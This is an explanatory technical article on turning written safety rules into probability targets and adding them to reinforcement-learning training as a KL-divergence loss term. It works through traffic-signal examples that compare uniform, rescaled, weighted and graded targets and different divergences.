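# Adding hand-written safety rules to reinforcement learning as an extra loss term

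## Background: learning from reward, and the places where a safety rule can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. Designers often know things about safety that the reward leaves out, and they can write that knowledge down as safety rules, which mark certain actions as forbidden, allowed or preferred in a given situation. A violation is an action or outcome that breaks such a rule.

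One way to use the rules is to convert them into a preference over actions. Training reduces a number called the loss, and the designer adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the agent's preference moves away from the one derived from the rules. The penalty is often a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The clearest example is the traffic-light controller in *SafeLight* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023).

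### States, rewards and the value of an action

For example, an agent might control the signal at a single crossroads, picking a new phase every few seconds. A phase is a set of traffic movements that get green together. The state s is what the sensors report, such as queue lengths or the position and speed of each approaching car. The action a depends on the design. In some designs the phases follow a fixed order and the agent only lengthens or shortens them; in others it may pick any phase next and hold it for a fixed time. The reward r usually measures how well traffic moves, for instance as the negative of the time that vehicles spent waiting. The policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

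A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates discounting with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Later rewards have to count because a green light for an empty side street may cause no immediate delay but still lengthen the main queue for minutes.

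Three quantities describe how good a state or an action is, and Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them as follows. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The advantage is the difference between the two:

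A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state.

Suppose the signal can give drivers turning left either a permitted turn, where they go when they see a gap in the oncoming traffic, or a protected turn, where the oncoming traffic has a red light. The reward is minus the minutes that vehicles wait. If Q is −9 for the permitted turn and −11 for the protected one, and the policy picks each half of the time, then V is −10 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The permitted turn looks better, but the reward doesn't account for the danger of turning across fast traffic.

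The agent does not know Q and has to estimate it. Deep Q-learning does this with a neural network whose parameters are θ. After each step there are two estimates to compare: the old one, Q(s,a;θ), and a slightly better informed one, made of the reward that has just arrived and the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error. The loss is its square, averaged over many recorded steps:

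L_TD = average of ( r + γ·max_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻) − Q(s,a;θ) )²

With a reward of −2, γ = 0.9 and a best next action worth −8, the new estimate is −9.2. If the old estimate was −9, it is off by 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04, so gradient descent lowers Q(s,a) slightly.

θ⁻ denotes the target network, a frozen copy of the network that is updated only occasionally. Without it, every update would also change the value the network is trained to match, which can make learning unstable. The maximum also biases the target upward, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often high by chance. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by using the current network to choose the next action and the frozen copy to estimate its value.

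The recorded steps come from a replay memory. The original algorithm in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) samples steps from this memory at random, because consecutive steps are too similar to train on efficiently. To explore, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε; otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q. Because of these random actions, the agent will still occasionally try a dangerous action during training, however low the network has learned to rate it.

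### Networks that output advantages or a policy

A penalty on the agent's preference needs some output of the network to act on. The dueling network of Wang and colleagues provides one. It splits into two branches near the end, one giving the single number V(s) and the other giving a number A(s,a) for every action. The last layer combines them:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − mean over a′ of A(s,a′)

The subtraction is needed because a plain sum does not determine V and the advantages uniquely. Adding 5 to V and subtracting 5 from every advantage, for example, leaves Q the same. The resulting advantages differ by a constant from those defined above, which does not change the order of the actions. Wang and colleagues accept this difference in exchange for more stable training.

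The split helps where many actions are worth nearly the same. In Enduro, an Atari driving game, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. On a small corridor task with five actions, the dueling network learned about as fast as an ordinary one. When the experimenters added do-nothing actions, bringing the total to ten and then twenty, the dueling network learned faster than the ordinary one.

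Actor-critic methods give the policy an output of its own. The actor produces π(a|s) and the critic produces V(s); in the version that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) trained in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the two share every layer except the last. Each has its own loss. In the simple form that *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) sets out, the agent first estimates the advantage of the action it took from a single step:

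Â = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

The two losses, again averaged over many steps, are then

L_critic = ( r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) )²

L_actor = −Â·log π(a|s)

The critic's loss is again the squared temporal-difference error, with V in place of Q, and its update treats r + γ·V(s′) as a fixed target. The actor's loss falls when the policy gives more probability to actions that turned out better than average and less to those that turned out worse. The actor's update treats Â as a fixed number.

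The gradients of the two losses can differ a lot in size, so the designer weights the critic's loss before adding the losses together. Mnih and colleagues also include the policy's entropy, with a weight β. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, and raising it stops the policy from settling too early on one mediocre action. The entropy term is an auxiliary loss term, which is a quantity added to the loss from reward so that gradient descent works on both together. Weighted sums like this are common in reinforcement learning, including in work unrelated to safety.

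### Putting the agent's preference and the rules on one scale

An actor already outputs probabilities. A Q-network outputs advantages, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(A(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(A(b)/τ)

A lower temperature τ shifts probability toward the action with the higher advantage. In the left-turn example, with advantages of +1 and −1, a temperature of 1 gives the permitted turn a probability of 0.88 and the protected turn 0.12. The split is 0.98 to 0.02 at τ = 0.5 and 0.73 to 0.27 at τ = 2. Adding the same constant to every advantage leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the offset in the dueling network does not affect them.

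These probabilities are the agent's learned preference, π. In Q-learning they need not match how often the agent takes each action, because it takes the highest-rated action except when it moves at random. The softmax only turns the agent's ratings into probabilities, so that one can compare them with the rule target p, the probabilities over actions that the designer derives from the safety rules.

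The KL divergence does the comparing:

KL(p||π) = Σ_a p(a)·log( p(a)/π(a) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Say the oncoming traffic is fast, and the rule target gives 0.1 to the permitted turn and 0.9 to the protected one. Against a learned preference of 0.881 and 0.119, using natural logarithms,

KL(p||π) = 0.1·ln(0.1/0.881) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.119) ≈ −0.22 + 1.82 = 1.60

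If training makes the two advantages equal, the learned preference becomes 0.5 and 0.5 and the divergence falls to 0.37. Reversing the order of the arguments gives KL(π||p), which is 1.68 for the first pair, and changes which disagreements are penalized most.

### Four points of entry

Traffic engineers have rules for this situation. Under one guideline, which Du and colleagues take from the US Federal Signal Timing Manual, a permitted left turn counts as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of the oncoming traffic (the speed that 85 per cent of vehicles do not exceed) is above 45 miles per hour. Du and colleagues discuss four places where a program that checks such rules can connect to an agent's training: the state, the reward, the loss and the action.

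Connecting the safety rule to the state means giving the network the checker's verdict as an extra input. Du and colleagues pass the verdict through a separate small layer and join the result to the other features. This achieves little by itself, because a loss built only from waiting times does not train the network to treat the new input as a warning. They use it only with a change to the reward or the loss.

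Changing the reward is the most familiar approach. The designer subtracts a penalty whenever the agent breaks a rule and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Because the return adds up rewards over time, the agent can also learn to avoid states that tend to lead to violations later. The size of the penalty is hard to set. Du and colleagues found that earlier traffic controllers with mixed rewards of this sort were very sensitive to the weights and slow to learn. If the penalty depends on actual crashes, the agent also needs a great deal of experience, because crashes are rare in training.

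A loss term acts on the network directly. In every state visited during training, it can compare the network's preferences over all actions with the rule's target. This comparison doesn't require a crash, and it includes actions the agent has never tried in that state. The drawback is another weight to tune. Du and colleagues expect that it would have to be set separately for each intersection, which they think would require transportation specialists to understand the learning algorithm first.

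The last option is to leave the agent's preferences alone and intervene after it chooses an action. An override, or shield, blocks or replaces the action if a rule forbids it. At the crossroads, it would turn the signal for the permitted left turn red instead. An override works whatever the agent prefers and, unlike a loss term, also catches random exploratory actions. But frequent overrides give the agent confusing feedback, and Du and colleagues warn that they can cause training to fluctuate and make convergence difficult.

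People can also pass on knowledge of safety without writing any rule. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Decision-making for Lane-change of Autonomous Vehicles via Human Demonstration-aided Reinforcement Learning*, put recordings of a human driver into the replay memory of a dueling double Q-network. Their agent had no collisions in 30 simulated test runs, compared with a collision rate of 16.7 per cent without the recordings. Thirty runs is a small sample, and the method produces no explicit rule that anyone could read or check.

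### The combined loss

Whatever the learning algorithm, the loss-based approach has the same general form:

L = L_reward + λ·L_safety

L_reward is the squared temporal-difference error, or the actor and critic losses together. L_safety measures the policy's disagreement with the rules, for example with a KL divergence, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that disagreement counts. At λ = 0 the agent learns from reward alone. At any finite λ, gradient descent lowers the sum L_reward + λL_safety, and the minimum may well still give a forbidden action some probability if that action reduces waiting time enough.

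The entropy term in actor-critic training is closely related to a safety penalty. For n actions, KL(π||uniform) equals log n minus the entropy of π, so raising the entropy is the same as pulling the policy towards equal probabilities. Wang and Uchibe (2026) also point out this equivalence in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*. Replacing the uniform distribution with the rule target turns the exploration bonus into a safety penalty.

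The more common formulation of safe reinforcement learning, used from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) to *CSPO* (2026), assigns a cost to unsafe events and seeks the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays within a fixed limit. With the combined loss, the designer instead fixes the weight λ and finds out how many violations remain by training the agent.

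KL penalties and limits are also used without written rules. Achiam and colleagues cap the divergence between one version of the policy and the next so that no single update goes badly wrong, and developers who fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning often penalise distance from the pretrained model. Both methods keep the policy close to an earlier product of training, including any bad behaviour it learned, whereas a rule target comes from rules that people wrote.

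## Turning a written rule into preferences over actions

A traffic engineer might write the rule "do not switch to this phase while a vehicle is crossing". The loss can only use this rule as a probability distribution over actions. Someone first writes a test that a program can run on the current state to sort the actions into allowed and forbidden. The designer then assigns a probability to each action, which gives the rule target p. The rule is little help in choosing these probabilities, because it mentions only one phase and p must include a probability for every phase.

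### From a sentence to a set of allowed actions

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write each rule as a condition paired with the set of actions that are acceptable when the condition holds. In a grid world with traps, their safety rule applies when the agent is next to a trap, and the set contains every action except moves into the trap. When several rules apply, the program keeps only the actions that appear in all of their sets.

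Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, build each rule's condition from spatial relations between the agent and nearby objects. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, one of their rules forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above the agent. The program tests each action in turn and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The test uses only where things are now, because judging an action by the state it leads to would require a model of how the environment behaves.

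The crossing-vehicle rule fits this form once somebody decides what counts as crossing, including whether a car waiting in the middle of the junction to turn left counts. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives a similar example from traffic law, which forbids proceeding at a red light but permits a right turn on red if it is safe. Human drivers understand this at once, but a program also needs definitions stating that turning right counts as proceeding and that, for example, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Neufeld passes the rules, the definitions and the facts of the current state to a theorem prover, which determines whether the rules forbid a given action.

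That example mixes a prohibition with a permission, and legal rules also contain obligations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for learning agents, covers all three and treats them as defeasible, so one norm can override another. If the agent takes one action at a time, a prohibition removes an action from the allowed set, an obligation removes every action except the required one, and a permission restores an action that a prohibition had removed.

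### Targets for a signal with four phases

Suppose a traffic signal has four possible phases, with advantages of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. At τ = 1, the softmax gives learned preferences π of about 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. A vehicle is still crossing the path of phase 1, so the rule forbids that phase, even though it has the highest learned preference. The table shows five targets a designer could derive from this situation.

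| Distribution | Phase 1 (forbidden) | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preference π | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 |
| Uniform over the allowed phases | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| π without phase 1, rescaled | 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Weighted rule, weight 3 | 0.040 | 0.486 | 0.295 | 0.179 |
| Graded, phase 1 safe with probability 0.28 | 0.190 | 0.410 | 0.249 | 0.151 |
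| Rule-based controller that favours phase 3 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.877 | 0.002 |

The uniform target requires only the yes/no test. Nikonova and colleagues draw from this distribution when their override replaces an unsafe action. As a target for a loss term, it also treats the three allowed phases as equally good, which the engineer never wrote. The forward KL divergence KL(p||π) is 0.69 here. If the agent dropped phase 1 completely and kept the other three in their present proportions, the divergence would still be 0.08, and gradient descent would keep making their advantages more equal. The agent would lose some of what it had learned about delay without becoming any safer.

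Removing the forbidden phase from π and rescaling the rest avoids this:

p(a) = π(a) / Σ_b π(b) for allowed actions, and 0 for forbidden ones,

where the sum runs over the allowed actions b. Phase 2 stays 1.65 times as probable as phase 3. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, point out that many overrides already produce this distribution implicitly, by drawing actions from π until one passes the test. It is also the distribution that satisfies the rule with the least change to π, as measured by KL(p||π), which is 0.61 here.

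The two targets have opposite effects on the gaps between the allowed phases during training. If the designer holds p fixed during an update, the slope of KL(p||π) with respect to each advantage is π(a) − p(a) at τ = 1. Both targets lower phase 1 by the same amount. The uniform target raises phase 4 most (0.232, against 0.057 for phase 2), so the gaps between the allowed phases shrink. The rescaled target raises phase 2 most (0.230, against 0.085 for phase 4), which keeps the order but widens the gaps while phase 1 still has some probability. Early in training that order is mostly noise, and the rescaled target will amplify it a little.

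Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) faced a related problem in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, where they trained text classifiers on logical rules. Their target also comes from the network's own output and is poor at first, so they start with a low weight on imitating it and raise the weight later. This schedule is poorly suited to a safety rule because an agent is most likely to choose dangerous actions when it is untrained.

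Hu and colleagues also allow rules that are less than absolute. Each rule has a weight w, and the target becomes

p(a) ∝ π(a)·exp(−w·v(a)),

where v(a) is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, with values in between for partial violations. An infinite weight gives the rescaled target back. At τ = 1, a weight of 3 has the same effect as subtracting 3 from the advantage of phase 1, which leaves it a probability of 0.04. The order of the allowed phases doesn't change. The weight w shapes the target itself and is separate from the penalty weight λ.

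A graded target takes its numbers from estimates of risk instead. Yang and colleagues write the safety knowledge as a logic program whose facts carry probabilities. In their driving example, the sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The target multiplies each action's probability by its chance of being safe and rescales:

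p(a) = π(a)·P(safe|a) / Σ_b π(b)·P(safe|b)

The table gives phase 1 a 0.28 probability of being safe and treats the other three phases as certainly safe. Those three keep their order here, but phase 3 would overtake phase 2 if phase 2 were safe only half of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that, by the program's own estimates, the new distribution is never less safe than π. This guarantee is modest, since the target in the example still gives a probability of 0.19 to phase 1, which leads to a crash 72 per cent of the time. An agent that matched the target perfectly would keep choosing phase 1, which is partly why Yang and colleagues add a separate safety term to the loss.

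### Using a controller that already exists

Engineers often have a working rule-based controller before they consider reinforcement learning, and its output can serve as p. *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020) shows one way to turn such rules into probabilities. Its rules have the form "if the car's deviation to the right is large, then steer left", where "large" has a value between 0 and 1. In one example, the value is 0 up to a deviation of 2, then rises steadily to 1 at a deviation of 4. A rule with several conditions takes the lowest of their values, and an action's score is the highest value among the rules that recommend it. A softmax with a temperature of 0.1 then turns the scores into probabilities. The last row of the table comes from scores of 0.4 for phase 2, 0.6 for phase 3 and 0 for the others.

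This target replaces the agent's ranking with the controller's, so phase 3 now comes first. It also gives phases 1 and 4 the same value, 0.002, although phase 1 is dangerous and phase 4 only lacks a rule in its favour. Rules of this form can recommend an action but cannot forbid one. Zhang, Hao and colleagues wanted faster learning rather than safety, and in their system the rules' influence shrinks during training.

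Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* that a KL penalty towards a mediocre controller can keep the agent from finding better behaviour. Some researchers loosen the penalty gradually, but Rana and colleagues note that the rate needs careful tuning. A controller is a reasonable target if the designer trusts its choices as well as its prohibitions. If only the prohibitions matter, the designer can extract them and use the rescaled target.

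### Silence, conflict and no way out

Most of the time no vehicle is in the way and the rule does not apply. Zhang, Gao and colleagues then leave the choice to the agent. The rescaled target does the same automatically, because with nothing to remove, p equals π and the divergence is zero. The uniform target becomes 0.25 for each of the four phases, and the divergence is 0.15. The safety term then acts as an entropy bonus and pulls the agent towards random switching at an empty junction. A fuzzy controller with no active rule has the same problem, since the softmax of four zeros is also uniform. With the uniform or fuzzy target, the designer has to set the term to zero whenever no rule applies.

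Rules can also conflict. Suppose a second rule requires phase 1 when an ambulance approaches on that road. The first rule accepts only phases 2, 3 and 4, so no phase satisfies both. Zhang, Gao and colleagues ignore the whole rule set when this happens. The agent can then choose phase 1 with the vehicle still in the way, and a third, unrelated rule about phase 4 no longer applies either.

Weighting conflicting rules produces a compromise. With a weight of 3 on the crossing rule and 1 on the ambulance rule, phase 1 ends up with a probability of 0.10. Neufeld instead ranks the rules, and the higher-ranked rule overrides the lower one. This seems better for safety rules, because a one-in-ten chance of a collision is not an acceptable compromise, but people have to rank the rules in advance. Zhang, Gao and colleagues use a simpler version for one kind of conflict. They separate safety rules from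 rules of thumb, and if no action satisfies both, the program picks one that the safety rules allow.

If the rules forbid every action, the uniform and rescaled targets both divide by zero. Nikonova and colleagues then choose uniformly among all actions, which ignores that some violations are much worse than others. The supervisor program that Neufeld builds on scores each action by how much of the rule system it violates and recommends the least bad ones. Finite rule weights have a similar effect without needing a special case, because an action that breaks two rules loses more probability than an action that breaks only one of them.

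The graded target also stays defined as long as some action has a chance of being safe. But if all four phases are equally dangerous, the safety factor cancels and p equals π, so the penalty is zero in one of the worst situations the agent can face. For a traffic signal, the best remedy may be to add an action that no rule forbids, such as red on every approach, rather than to change the loss.

### False sensor readings

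To apply a yes/no test, a program has to round uncertain readings to yes or no. If the detector's estimate that a vehicle is crossing rises from 0.49 to 0.51, rounding at 0.5 drops the rescaled target for phase 1 from 0.455 to 0. The graded target, with the same 0.9 chance of a crash as before, falls only from 0.318 to 0.311. A false alarm therefore distorts the graded target less, and a weak signal of a real vehicle still lowers it somewhat.

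Yang and colleagues argue that rounding harms safety, but their experiments only weakly support this. In three simulated games, they compared their method with a shield that rounds its readings. Their agents committed 24.5 per cent fewer violations with noisy sensors and 25.7 per cent fewer with perfect sensors, where there was nothing to round. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the methods. The noisy sensors were also more than 99 per cent accurate, so this was an easy test for rounding. The graded target also assumes that the uncertain facts are independent of one another, which is false for readings from two cameras in the same fog.

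In a simulator, the program can avoid some of this by evaluating the rule on the vehicles' true positions while the network sees only the noisy readings. Hu and colleagues mention a similar advantage for classifiers, which need the rules during training but can work without them afterward. The network may still misread a scene after training, when the loss term can no longer correct it.

### Continuous actions

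Some signal controllers choose a number, such as the length of the next green, instead of a phase. A rule like "give pedestrians at least 12 seconds" allows a range of values. The rescaled target cuts off the part of the policy's probability density below 12 seconds and scales up the rest. A uniform target also needs an upper limit, because probability can't be spread evenly over an unlimited range. Yang and colleagues used logic programs that handle only discrete actions, and for a racing game they replaced continuous steering, gas and brake with five fixed actions.

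Rana and colleagues turn the single number that an existing controller outputs into a bell curve. They run the controller on many copies of the sensor reading, each with a little random noise, and take the mean and variance of the outputs. They also set a minimum spread, because a controller that barely reacts to noise would otherwise give a single point and leave the learned policy no influence. They use the curve to choose actions rather than as a target for a loss, but it could serve as p. If the spread is too small, the best action may be out of reach, and if it is too large, the curve can include unsafe actions. With a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, about 5 per cent of the curve lies below the 12-second limit, so the designer would have to cut it off there.

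When several rules concern the same continuous action, Zhang, Hao and colleagues average the rules' outputs, weighted by rule strength. This is also risky, because if one rule steers a car left around an obstacle and an equally strong rule steers it right, the average would steer it straight into the obstacle.

### When the agent's choice is already safe

A designer may also want to switch the term off once the agent makes safe choices by itself. Du and colleagues do this in SafeLight by setting the term to zero when the agent's action is safe. But checking only the chosen action can switch the term off too soon. Suppose training has lowered the advantage of phase 1 to 0.49 and left the others unchanged. Phase 2, at 0.5, is now the agent's first choice, so the term is zero, even though π still gives phase 1 a probability of 0.334, against 0.337 for phase 2. A Q-learning agent would avoid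 phase 1 by a tiny margin that the next update might reverse. An actor that samples from π would still choose phase 1 a third of the time. It is safer to keep the term on until the forbidden actions have very little probability left. The rescaled target needs no switch, because the divergence is minus the logarithm of the total probability of the allowed actions and shrinks to zero as that total approaches 1.

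## Which divergence to use

For the four-phase signal, the forward KL divergence KL(p||π) is 0.607 with the rescaled target and 0.689 with the uniform one. Both targets express the same rule against switching to phase 1 while a vehicle is crossing, and both are compared with the same agent, so the extra 0.082 must penalise something other than breaking the rule.

### What the forward divergence penalises

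Let P be the total probability that the policy gives to the allowed phases, here 0.276 + 0.167 + 0.102 = 0.545. Let π_allowed be the policy without phase 1, rescaled to add up to 1, so that π(a) = P·π_allowed(a) for every allowed phase. For any target p that gives forbidden actions no probability,

KL(p||π) = Σ_a p(a)·ln( p(a) / (P·π_allowed(a)) ) = KL(p||π_allowed) − ln P

P comes out of the sum because the values of p(a) add up to 1.

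The term −ln P is 0.607 and depends only on how much probability the forbidden phase has. The term KL(p||π_allowed) compares the target's ranking of the allowed phases with the agent's. For the uniform target it is

⅓·( ln(0.333/0.506) + ln(0.333/0.307) + ln(0.333/0.186) ) ≈ ⅓·( −0.418 + 0.082 + 0.582 ) ≈ 0.082

This part remains even if the agent drops phase 1 completely. Once the allowed phases have 99 per cent of the probability, with their relative proportions unchanged, −ln P is only 0.010 and the ranking term makes up most of the penalty.

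With the rescaled target, p equals π_allowed, so the ranking term is zero and only −ln P remains. This is the semantic loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy satisfies a logical rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced it for neural networks in general and proved that it is the only formula that satisfies a few intuitive assumptions. In that paper, the network gives a probability to each of several true-or-false variables, and one of the example rules requires exactly one of them to be true. A softmax policy always picks exactly one action, so for a rule about single actions, P is just the sum of the allowed actions' probabilities.

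The semantic loss and the forward KL match only for yes/no rules. Suppose phase 1 is safe with probability 0.28, as in the graded target. The policy then acts safely with probability 0.672, which gives a semantic loss of 0.397. The forward KL to the graded target is only 0.156, because that target still gives phase 1 some probability. Yang and colleagues calculate the semantic loss after their shield has adjusted the policy, which gives 0.147 here. With a yes/no rule, the adjusted policy is always safe, so their loss would be zero from the start and would not train the network.

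### Reverse KL and targets with zeros

Reverse KL, KL(π||p), averages the log ratio under the agent's probabilities. The target gives phase 1 zero probability, so the term for that phase is 0.455·ln(0.455/0), which is infinite. It would still be infinite if the agent gave phase 1 a probability of one in a million, and a softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Neither the uniform nor the rescaled target therefore works with reverse KL as it stands.

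The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes a little of the uniform distribution into the target. For n actions,

p̃(a) = (1 − η)·p(a) + η/n

With four phases and η = 0.04, the uniform target becomes 0.01 for phase 1 and 0.33 for each of the others. The reverse KL is then

0.455·ln(0.455/0.01) + 0.276·ln(0.276/0.33) + 0.167·ln(0.167/0.33) + 0.102·ln(0.102/0.33) ≈ 1.737 − 0.049 − 0.114 − 0.120 ≈ 1.45

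This number depends heavily on η. The divergence is 2.50 if phase 1 gets 0.001 in the target instead of 0.01, and 3.54 if it gets 0.0001. In effect, η is a second penalty weight that acts only on forbidden actions, so a designer who picks it just to avoid dividing by zero also sets the strength of the rule. Smoothing changes forward KL only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.634.

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) smooth a target in this way in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. They start from a policy that stays within a safe set of states, such as a hand-crafted controller, and penalise the reverse KL between the learned policy and a smoothed copy of the starting policy. They argue that the smoothing does not affect safety because the unsmoothed policy chooses the actions while the agent gathers experience.

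That covers training but not what the agent does afterwards. For discrete actions, Lim and colleagues show that the best policy under their penalty is proportional to p̃(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). If p̃ is 0.01 for the forbidden phase and 0.33 for an allowed one, the forbidden phase becomes more probable than the allowed one once its Q is higher by more than λ·ln 33, or about 3.5λ. Lowering the forbidden phase's p̃ to 0.001 raises that gap to about 5.8λ. They tested the penalty on two small benchmark tasks, FrozenLake and CartPole, and didn't compare it with forward KL.

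### How hard each direction pulls

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a large penalty can have a small gradient. Under the softmax,

ln π(b) = A(b)/τ − ln Σ_c exp(A(c)/τ)

Raising A(a) slightly therefore changes ln π(b) at a rate of (1 − π(a))/τ if b is a, and −π(a)/τ otherwise. In the forward KL only −Σ p(b)·ln π(b) depends on the advantages, so for a fixed target

∂KL(p||π)/∂A(a) = ( π(a) − p(a) )/τ

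The rescaled target changes whenever π does, but the gradient is the same whether or not the designer freezes the target during the update. Differentiating −ln P directly also gives (π(a) − π_allowed(a))/τ for an allowed action and π(a)/τ for a forbidden one.

In the reverse KL, the agent's probabilities appear both inside the logarithm and as the weights of the average. Differentiating both gives

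∂KL(π||p)/∂A(a) = (π(a)/τ)·( ln( π(a)/p(a) ) − KL(π||p) )

The term in brackets is the difference between the action's log ratio and the average log ratio. An action's advantage goes down only if its log ratio is above that average.

With the smoothed target from above and τ = 1, the forward KL gradients for the four phases are 0.445, −0.054, −0.163 and −0.228, and the reverse KL gradients are 1.075, −0.451, −0.357 and −0.267. Reverse KL pushes phase 1 down more than twice as hard as forward KL does. Among the allowed phases, reverse KL most strongly raises phase 2, which the agent already prefers, while forward KL most strongly raises phase 4.

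The comparison changes when the agent puts nearly all its probability on the forbidden phase. The table gives the gradient on the advantage of phase 1 for the same target, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other phases. The last column uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence based on KL.

| Probability of phase 1 | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
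| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 0.134 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.107 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.023 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

When phase 1 has a probability of 0.999, the reverse KL is 4.59, a large penalty, but nearly all of the average comes from phase 1. The bracket is therefore close to zero, and gradient descent barely changes the policy. This is a serious weakness in a safety term, because the correction matters most when the agent gives a dangerous action a very high probability. Probabilities this high aren't rare, since a lead of 8 in advantage over each of the other phases produces one at τ = 1, and a lead of 0.8 is enough at τ = 0.1.

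Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, describe the same difference in terms of convexity. With a softmax, forward KL is a convex function of the action scores, so it has no poor local minima, whereas reverse KL is generally not convex. Even with forward KL, the loss is not convex in the weights of the neural network that produces the scores.

Reverse KL does have an advantage when the reward conflicts with the rule. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on training language models, defines both objectives as expected reward minus a weighted divergence. If we treat the four advantages as fixed rewards for a single decision and set the weight to 0.5, the best policy gives phase 1 a probability of 0.05 with reverse KL and the smoothed target, and 0.39 with forward KL and the uniform target.

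The forward penalty is mild at moderate probabilities. If an agent picks a forbidden action half of the time, the penalty is only ln 2, or 0.69, plus whatever the ranking term adds. Doubling the weight λ to 1 removes phase 1 from the forward optimum but leaves it with a probability of 0.02 in the reverse optimum, so a designer who switches direction has to tune λ again.

### When the policy cannot match the target

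A softmax over four phases can match any target that has no zeros, so both directions of KL lead to the same policy if the penalty is the whole loss. A policy for continuous actions is usually a single bell curve, which cannot match a target with two peaks. Chan and colleagues explain that forward KL then spreads the curve over both peaks, because it heavily penalizes missing either one. Reverse KL settles on one peak, because it heavily penalizes putting probability in the gap between them.

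A safety rule can easily create such a gap. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, and the target has one peak at a steering value of −1 and one at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The car hits the obstacle if it steers between −0.5 and 0.5, which has a probability of 0.6 per cent under the target. The bell curve closest to the target in forward KL has the same mean and variance, so it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.02. A car that steers according to this curve hits the obstacle 38 per cent of the time.

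When the safe actions form separate groups and the policy is a single bell curve, reverse KL is the better choice. It would place the curve around one of the peaks, which may be the slower route but is a safe one. Another option is a policy that can have several peaks. A minimum green time of 12 seconds allows one unbroken range of actions, so there is no unsafe gap where forward KL could place the curve.

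### Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + π)/2:

JS(p,π) = ½·KL(p||m) + ½·KL(π||m)

The midpoint between p and π is above zero wherever either one is, so the divergence is finite without smoothing. It never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693). In the example, it is 0.206 for the uniform target and 0.192 for the rescaled one.

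The Jensen-Shannon divergence's upper limit helps if some rule checks are wrong. If a faulty detector reports a vehicle that isn't there when the agent gives phase 1 a probability of 0.999, the semantic loss is 6.9, enough to dominate the average over a batch of states, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays below 0.7. Its drawback is a smaller gradient than reverse KL in every row of the table, as the last column shows. It seems more useful for tracking disagreement during training, where a fixed scale helps, than for correcting a confident agent.

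The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. This requires a distance between actions, which exists for green times but not for phases. Suppose one controller always gives pedestrians 8 seconds, another always gives 11, and the target is exactly 12. Neither controller overlaps with the target, so for both, the KL divergence is infinite in either direction and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2. The Wasserstein distances are 4 and 1 seconds, so reducing them moves the controllers toward the target. However, a distance in seconds doesn't measure danger, and the designer may want to penalise the first missing second more than the fourth.

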